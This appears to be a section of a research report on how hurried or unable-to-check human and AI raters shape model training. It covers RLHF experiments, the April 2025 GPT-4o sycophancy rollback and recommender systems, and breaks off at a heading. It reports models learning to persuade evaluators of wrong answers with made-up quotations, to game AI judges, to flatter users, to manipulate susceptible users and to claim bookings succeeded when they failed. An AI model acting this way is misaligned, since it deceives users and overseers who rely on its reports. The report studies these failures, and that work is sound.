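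A reward model that is given only the text can't learn to reward a delay directly. But if a developer asks users to compare a fast model with a slow one, users may rate the slow one higher because of the wait. Displayed reasoning is part of the text, so a reward model could learn to favour it if raters do.

### How much of this is due to haste?

A rater in a hurry may use length or structure as a shortcut because it often works. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a rater who always picked the longer answer would have done far better than the people who took part.

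Training on such choices can still go wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which longer answers are better only because they are more informative. A reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a model can then raise its score by adding words without adding information. Length was a fair sign of quality before training, but it becomes less reliable when training rewards padding.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how a test can hide a judge's reliance on a shortcut. Researchers had AI judges choose between answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers changed the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in 50% of pairs, accuracy dropped to just above chance. A judge that ignored the images and always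 picked the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time on the original data and 50% on the changed data, so the judges' original accuracy is weak evidence that they were using the images.

Some of the preference for longer answers arises in reward models, not in raters. Wu's reward models relied more on length after random swaps had weakened the raters' preferences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the shorter answer two times out of three. Length was related to raters' choices in about the same way in the data behind the reward models they tested, yet those models still scored the longer answer higher. Slower and more careful raters would not necessarily have prevented this.

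AI judges have many of the same biases, even without time pressure. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges, seven of them reward models, for up to 12 biases. Changing the cues overturned between 10.2% and 42.4% of a judge's correct verdicts. Length, formatting and answer order were among the most persistent biases. But not every judge favours length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, found that their preference for longer answers ranged from 11.3 percentage points above people's to about 2 points below.

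Some of the overturned verdicts reflect inconsistency more than bias. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least affected judge, changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Prometheus, the most affected, changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence that the cues biased it towards the worse answers.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict were generally more robust, but this is weak evidence that thinking longer protects against surface cues, because the reasoning models in the study were also larger and more capable than many of the others. Two reward models that score without written reasoning did about as well, with 11.4% of correct verdicts overturned on the nine biases that applied to them. Zhou and colleagues credit the models' larger and cleaner training data.

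These results show that a judge can prefer surface cues without being rushed. An AI judge could still have picked up that bias from hurried human raters, since developers train AI judges on human writing and often on human preferences.

An experiment on vision comes closer to showing how optimisation can affect hurried people's judgments. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten image-recognition programs to find small changes to photographs that made the programs mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They showed 38 people such images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and asked which of two animals or objects they had seen. The changes influenced people's answers, even though the optimisation had used no human feedback.

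The researchers used controls to rule out the possibility that the changes merely made the images harder to see. In one, they added the same pattern upside down, which spoils the picture about as much but should not suggest the other animal. In another, neither option was correct. For example, they might alter a photograph of an aeroplane to look more like a dog to the programs, then ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Since both answers were wrong, any tilt towards "dog" had to come from the alteration, not from lost accuracy.

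Elsayed and colleagues optimised images to fool hurried viewers, but kept the changes small enough that a person with unlimited time should still recognise the original object. They did not compare different viewing times, however. In a 2023 follow-up study, Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle alterations could sway people's choices even when they looked for as long as they liked. People in that study judged, for example, which of two images looked more like a cat, which is different from mistaking one animal for another. A short glance may make people easier to fool, but more time doesn't protect them from every alteration an optimiser can find.

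## Do models become more convincing without becoming more correct?

A model can raise its score with text that no person would approve of, but developers will soon notice if they read a few of its answers. A model whose wrong answers people accept is much harder to catch. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF produces such models in 2024 and presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

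### Two tasks and three rewards

In the question-answering task, a model receives a passage and a question about it, then chooses between two possible answers and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests, 34 on average.

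Wen and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They tried two reward models for the questions. A task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and a general one was trained on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site like compar:IA.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they studied how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

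People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The freelancers covered 250 questions in total, and the students covered 250 programming problems.

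The freelancers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were. A fully confident judgment earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. A programmer with no idea would make $5 on average by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

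### More approval, more mistakes

Training made the outputs more popular in all three cases, but hardly more correct.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

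An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, although the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, which adds errors when the answer is correct. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained than before, so the rise was not limited to a few people.

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' errors rose by 15.6 percentage points, but their approval of answers rose by only 6.0. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, approval of wrong answers must have risen by about 22 points, while approval of correct ones fell by about 10. Evaluators had become worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than simply more lenient.

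Before training, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers badly. For example, it might begin by arguing for one answer and end up arguing for another. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed with the model, citing those statistics.

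The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One evaluator accepted such a program even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its evaluator found the error because the code was clearly structured.

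### Rewarding correctness instead

To test whether reinforcement learning makes mistakes harder to spot regardless of the reward, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the outputs. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

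Rewarding a model for correctness can make its work harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately.

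Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for writing solutions that were correct and that convinced a much smaller AI system. As training went on, contractors judged these solutions more quickly and accurately, though the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone. The same training taught the model to write wrong solutions that convinced the small system when it was instructed to be "sneaky". In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, contractors caught fewer of these wrong solutions in later rounds of training. Training a model to be convincing can therefore help people judge its answers or mislead them, depending on whether the reward also requires the answers to be correct.

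### Were the evaluators hurried or unable to check?

Time limits probably constrained the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words and takes about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so an evaluator could read about a fifth of it in the three minutes allowed. These evaluators used the full three minutes on average, both before and after training, and the programmers used more than nine of their ten minutes.

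More time would probably have helped evaluators with the questions, since unhurried readers had established the correct answers. It is less clear that it would have helped with the programs, because some competitive programming problems are hard enough that a student might miss the bug even with an hour to look. Every evaluator worked under a time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect would have remained without one.

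The effect does not require haste among the raters whose judgments trained the models. The people who supplied judgments for the task-specific reward model were told to do their best and had no time limit, yet this reward model produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. However, they could not see the whole story, so they could not fully check an argument however long they took, which fits the explanation that raters were unable to check. Chatbot Arena's visitors chose their own pace, and Wen and colleagues suspect that many spend only about a minute. The programming reward used no raters during training.

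### A dispute about the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not tell whether an argument matched it. The model being trained saw only the start of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classed 88.6% of the shortened passages used in training as insufficient to answer the question.

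A model in this position can learn to argue persuasively even though it can rarely find the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. The trained model in the rerun also chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the reward model and the model in training the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the models the full passage.

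This reversal is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The researchers showed that training can improve accuracy when the models have the information they need, but not that people would have caught the remaining errors.

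They also found that the programming model received only part of the problem in about a third of cases, and that a limit of 384 tokens may have led it to write dense code. They did not rerun this part, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. That seems fair, because a reward for passing two easy tests favours programs that pass only easy tests, even if the model receives the whole problem.

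Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum post where the critique first appeared. They say that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters with limited time cannot check a long article either. They add that many companies shorten inputs during training. They also say that they never instructed their models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices and describes its set-up as standard practice.

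The reply uses the missing passage as a crude stand-in for haste. A rater with three minutes can look up a quotation and may catch an invented one, whereas a reward model without the passage cannot catch any. The experiment is good evidence that training on a reward that can't detect errors produces errors that hurried people miss, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

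### When the judge is an AI system

Later experiments have replaced the human evaluators with AI judges, which makes it easier to repeat the test under many conditions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

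Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. This matters because a judge can do no worse than accept everything, so

share accepted − share correct ≤ 1 − share correct

When the model was right 20% of the time, the gap between how convincing and how accurate it was reached 74 points out of a possible 80. When it could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap was only 9 points. Models that are usually right give few wrong answers that could convince people, so the danger is greatest on tasks they can barely do.

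The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. A larger model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers written before training and 77% of those written afterwards. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before, so padding did not cause the increase.

In Zhou's study, asking the judge to recompute the answer before giving a verdict barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, so its errors didn't come from a lack of time or ability. Seeing a plausible answer was enough to lead its own working to the same mistake. If people behave similarly, extra time will help only if they use it to work out an answer independently.

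Some judges are fooled much more easily than others. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on similar problems with 12 combinations of model and judge. The table shows some results for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
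|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

Training with even the best judge in the table did not improve accuracy. But Wang found no clear improvement from rewarding correct answers in this model either, so the judge may not be the reason. A model three times the size improved by about 5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but did not detectably improve with any of the judges. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

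### When the aim is to change someone's mind

Approving of an answer is close to being persuaded by it, and researchers have also trained AI systems directly to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then used it to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates (best-of-n sampling).

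With two open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Participants were not obviously rushed, since conversations lasted nine minutes on average even though people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. In one of the studies, participants retained between 36% and 42% of their initial change in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o.

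The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims, true or false, predicted persuasion. A model that makes more claims in a conversation may simply get more of them wrong.

An experiment with an AI listener suggests the opposite. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. An AI juror started each trial with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt, and the only substantial reward was the change in that belief. Over 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Arguments with fabrications also tended to move the juror further, even after the researchers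 controlled for the strength of each case.

The two findings may differ because people can draw on what they know about politics, while the juror had little information beyond the case record. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications. Models later in training were worse at this, even though the fabrications had become more obvious. Some of the false claims therefore look more like confusion than deliberate deceit, but either way they mislead a listener who cannot check them.

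Seeing an assistant make errors only partly protects people from being misled by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned after each conversation whether the assistant had been right. An unhelpful assistant persuaded them in 56% of first conversations and 35% of fourth conversations. By the end, they knew it was often wrong, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time on a final question, perhaps because they were less sure of their own answers.

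### Larger models

Wen and colleagues' models were small even in 2024, so their results may not apply to today's leading systems. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of widely varying sizes the same further training and then compared them. Each tenfold increase in computing power made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive. Larger models also made more accurate claims, so scale alone does not seem to force a choice between persuasiveness and accuracy.

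The researchers' method of selecting persuasive replies had a weaker effect on commercial models, adding about 0.6 points on average. They suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. The result doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained such a model directly on persuasion or approval.

Differences in developers' own training had much larger effects. The March 2025 and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. We would expect this if the newer version had learned more from people's approval. But outsiders could not see how OpenAI had changed the training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether human feedback was responsible.

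## What happened when products were tuned to users' immediate reactions?

Outsiders rarely learn how a company has changed a model's training, but OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with a GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Meta and Anthropic have also published research on their own users' reactions, and recommender systems provide some older evidence.

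### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

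Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different people. The small number of users who tried the combined model seemed to like it, and most of the company's other tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks.

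The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is certain that it added the thumbs signal, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic and that its tests missed the problem. It is less certain about the cause, but believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the same model without the thumbs signal would have tested that signal's effect more directly, but neither account reports such a test.

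Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering reply 1 point less than a frank one. If two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering reply, the frank reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering one scores 0.2 points higher after both. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the sycophancy solely to training on thumbs data, but OpenAI did not establish that this was the only cause.

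Haste is a less obvious explanation than users' liking for agreement, which would be enough on its own. People who click a thumb in ChatGPT have no deadline, and "short-term" feedback is feedback given soon after the answer, however long the person thought about it. Someone could consider a flattering reply for ten minutes and still approve of it, then regret following its advice a week later. OpenAI published nothing about how quickly people clicked, so haste may still have contributed.

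After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if A/B tests look good. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that breaks the company's own guidelines. The commitment doesn't specify how to measure benefit, and a thumbs-up is one of the easiest measures to collect.

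### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is easier to interpret, because the team trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the versions and collected reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

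| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 280 extra per million replies. The smaller increase was estimated at 9.7%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

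The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model trained on expert raters' comparisons. They may have fallen partly because training limited how far the model could drift, so training it towards hearts left less room to improve anything else. Han and colleagues in fact found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated.

The goodbyes show how a reward model can treat a sign of satisfaction as a cause of it. People often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The trained model then began ending conversations before users had finished. In one case it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and in another it kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions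 as the baseline.

Slower raters would not have prevented this. Someone who thought carefully before leaving a heart might still have left it on the last message.

The average length of the replies changed by only 1% or 2%. The team had made sure beforehand that the reward model's scores had little to do with length, but the model still exploited another surface cue.

The model also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth may be much of what people want, so some of the increase may reflect replies that users would still prefer on reflection.

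Meta also chose hearts as the signal partly in its own interest, because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. People who enjoy a chatbot probably both leave hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone return.

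### Learning whom to please

A model trained on user feedback can adapt its replies to the person giving the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Testing harmful replies on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they had language models play the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the simulated users' positive and negative reactions over several rounds.

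| Situation | Why simulated users approved | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful urge, such as drug use | They wanted support for it | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | They could not see the failure | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | They enjoyed it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
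| Asking about politics | They wanted agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

None of these results depends on users judging quickly. A user who cannot see that a booking has failed would believe the model even after an hour's thought, unless they checked with the airline. The smoker's feedback is misleading because the harm comes later, and the other two situations involve a wish for support or agreement.

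In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the conversations about harmful urges more realistic by having most users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their urges, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

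A calculation shows why a small minority of users can matter. Suppose 2% of users give +1 to a harmful reply and −1 to a sensible one, and the other 98% do the opposite. A model that is always sensible averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that is always harmful averages −0.96. A model that gives each group the reply it prefers averages 1. That is only 0.04 more than the always-sensible model, but the model can gain it without losing any approval from the majority.

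This kind of targeting is harder with paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, especially when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used another AI system to remove harmful conversations before each round of training, with mixed results. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to discourage people from travelling instead.

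These experiments show that a model can find and exploit susceptible users. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward exploitative replies, so the results don't measure how many real users would do the same.

### Approval and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related behaviour in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. For instance, Claude might tell someone that strangers are persecuting them, declare their partner "toxic", or write all their messages to a romantic interest. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

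To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average when people had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. These people often expressed regret. For example, some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false.

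Seeing the consequences may therefore correct some misplaced approval, though more time won't help people who never discover the mistake. The comparison is an imperfect test of this because it uses different conversations rather than the same people's ratings before and after they saw the consequences. The classifiers also used regret as one sign of harm, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to give low ratings.

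It is also unclear whether users liked the risky replies themselves. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Someone in distress may have given a thumbs-up because Claude was patient and available at any hour. The classifiers also made mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, favoured such replies. Using best-of-n sampling, they had it choose among up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowerment. Choosing from more candidates barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so the reward model did not simply copy the bias in the thumbs data, but it did not correct it either. An AI grader decided which replies were disempowering, and it sometimes classified similar replies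 differently.

The researchers write that human feedback is still central to training, alongside artificial data based on written principles. They warn that standard training may not be enough if the feedback mostly captures immediate satisfaction, and suggest using information about how people fare in the long run. Two of the four researchers are at least partly based outside Anthropic, so the group's views are not necessarily the company's policy.

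### Why people keep scrolling

Researchers were already studying this problem in recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips or may wish the host would take them away.

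In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which responds to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They assume that only the reflective self's utility counts as the user's own.

A visit consists of a series of items, such as posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average. Each item also takes up time in which the user could have done something else worth W. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. If the user could always leave once that interest ended, a visit would last 1/(1 − q) items on average.

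But the impulsive self may want to continue. After each item, there is a probability p that it moves on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. Once the reflective self has lost interest, the user sees an average of

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

further items, each of which costs W and is worth nothing. Adding the two parts gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

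A higher p makes visits longer and, if nothing else changes, makes the user worse off. If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self decides not to visit.

This example uses W = 1 and q = 0.5. In the third column of the table, v stays at 3. In the last column, items that appeal more to impulse are also more valuable, so v is 3 + 2p.

| Chance that impulse continues the visit (p) | Items per visit | Utility if v = 3 | Utility if v = 3 + 2p |
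|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 (user stays away) |

With v fixed, the platform can triple the length of visits by raising p from 0 to 0.8, but at 0.8 the user gains nothing from the time. Engagement climbs steadily up to that point, then collapses because raising p any further makes the user quit. In the last column, a moderate amount of impulsive appeal improves the user's visit, but a larger amount makes it worse.

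The platform can't tell from the length of a visit which situation it is in. Visits would also last three items on average if p were 0, q were two-thirds and v were 3. The user's utility would then be 6, twice what it is when impulse lengthens the visit to three items.

Engagement can be a misleading measure even when users have no impulsive self. If p is 0, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, a visit lasts five items and is worth 2.5. The two-item visit in the first row is shorter but worth more. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

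The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, and it fails because it assumes that people do what they want to do. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require a profit motive, though real platforms that sell advertising have one. The model applies more directly to a chatbot that developers tune to keep people talking than to one they tune on thumbs-ups, because in the model a user's impulsive self decides whether to continue, not whether an answer was good.

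### Choosing films in a hurry

The model assumes that impulsive choices differ from reflective ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Automating Automaticity* by giving people different amounts of time to choose and then training algorithms on their choices. No one has yet run that experiment with raters of AI answers.

Participants chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. One group had 5 minutes, was told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other had 15 minutes, was told this was plenty, and saw a slower clock.

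In the first experiment, with 981 people, those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For those with more time, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new users. On average, the first placed films from a user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second placed them about one place higher.

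A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The men favoured their own group by 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 points when not, but neither figure was statistically significant. Algorithms trained on their hurried choices still favoured the user's own group by 3.3 places, and those trained on their unhurried choices did so by 1.9 places.

Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can make a faint bias easier to see because it averages out much of the noise across many choices and turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places in a ranking. But it can also magnify a chance imbalance in its training data, so the second experiment's rankings are weak evidence that haste made people more biased. Even in the first experiment, the 1.7-point gap between the hurried and unhurried groups could plausibly be chance, judging by the significance levels of the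 two figures.

Of the studies of products and platforms here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of speed. The films' recommenders could not flatter anyone, and no company was trying to increase its revenue. But the clock and the messages also made some participants anxious, so stress may have contributed.

The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported deciding more carefully about friends than about posts. Among 662 American users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even when users said they wanted to see them just as much. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions shown to 436 users. Among Hindu and Muslim users in India, they likewise found religious bias in News Feed but none in friend suggestions.

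This fits the idea that quick choices produce more biased algorithms, but the two products differ in many other ways. For example, Facebook may have designed them for different purposes, and outsiders cannot see what data each one uses. The film experiment is better evidence about the effect of speed, though its stakes were lower.

### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for each of 806 American users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

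The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, but valued its tweets as a whole slightly more, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets, though not from tweets in general.

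Speed is only one possible reason for the mismatch. By April 2023, Twitter's algorithm was predicting ten kinds of engagement. Some, such as a retweet, can take a moment, but others, such as writing a reply or spending at least two minutes on a tweet, take longer. Someone can put a lot of thought into an angry reply and still wish they hadn't seen the tweet. The survey answers may also have been quick, since participants had about 20 tweets to get through. Some participants may have understated their taste for political fights to look good.

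Twitter may also have chosen to rank by engagement out of self-interest. Its internal experiments had found that doing so made people spend more time on the site, which would suit an advertising business. But a company that mistook time on the site for satisfaction might have made the same choice.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each reader said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan content than the algorithm's selection, mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents, including those that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

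Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook favoured people of the user's own race or religion more than the user's stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues found that stated preferences on Twitter favoured the user's own political side more than ranking by engagement did. Some biases may therefore be weaker when people say what they want, while others are preferences that people are happy to state. Milli and colleagues could not tell whether people would have welcomed more civil tweets from the other side, because each simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets.

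## Can raters be led to give more considered feedback?

To get more considered feedback, developers can not only give raters more time but also ask them a different question, make them think before answering, teach them to avoid a common mistake, ask them again once the consequences are known, or help them check. Most researchers who have tried these methods measured their effect on people's judgments but did not train a model on the resulting judgments.

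### Changing the question

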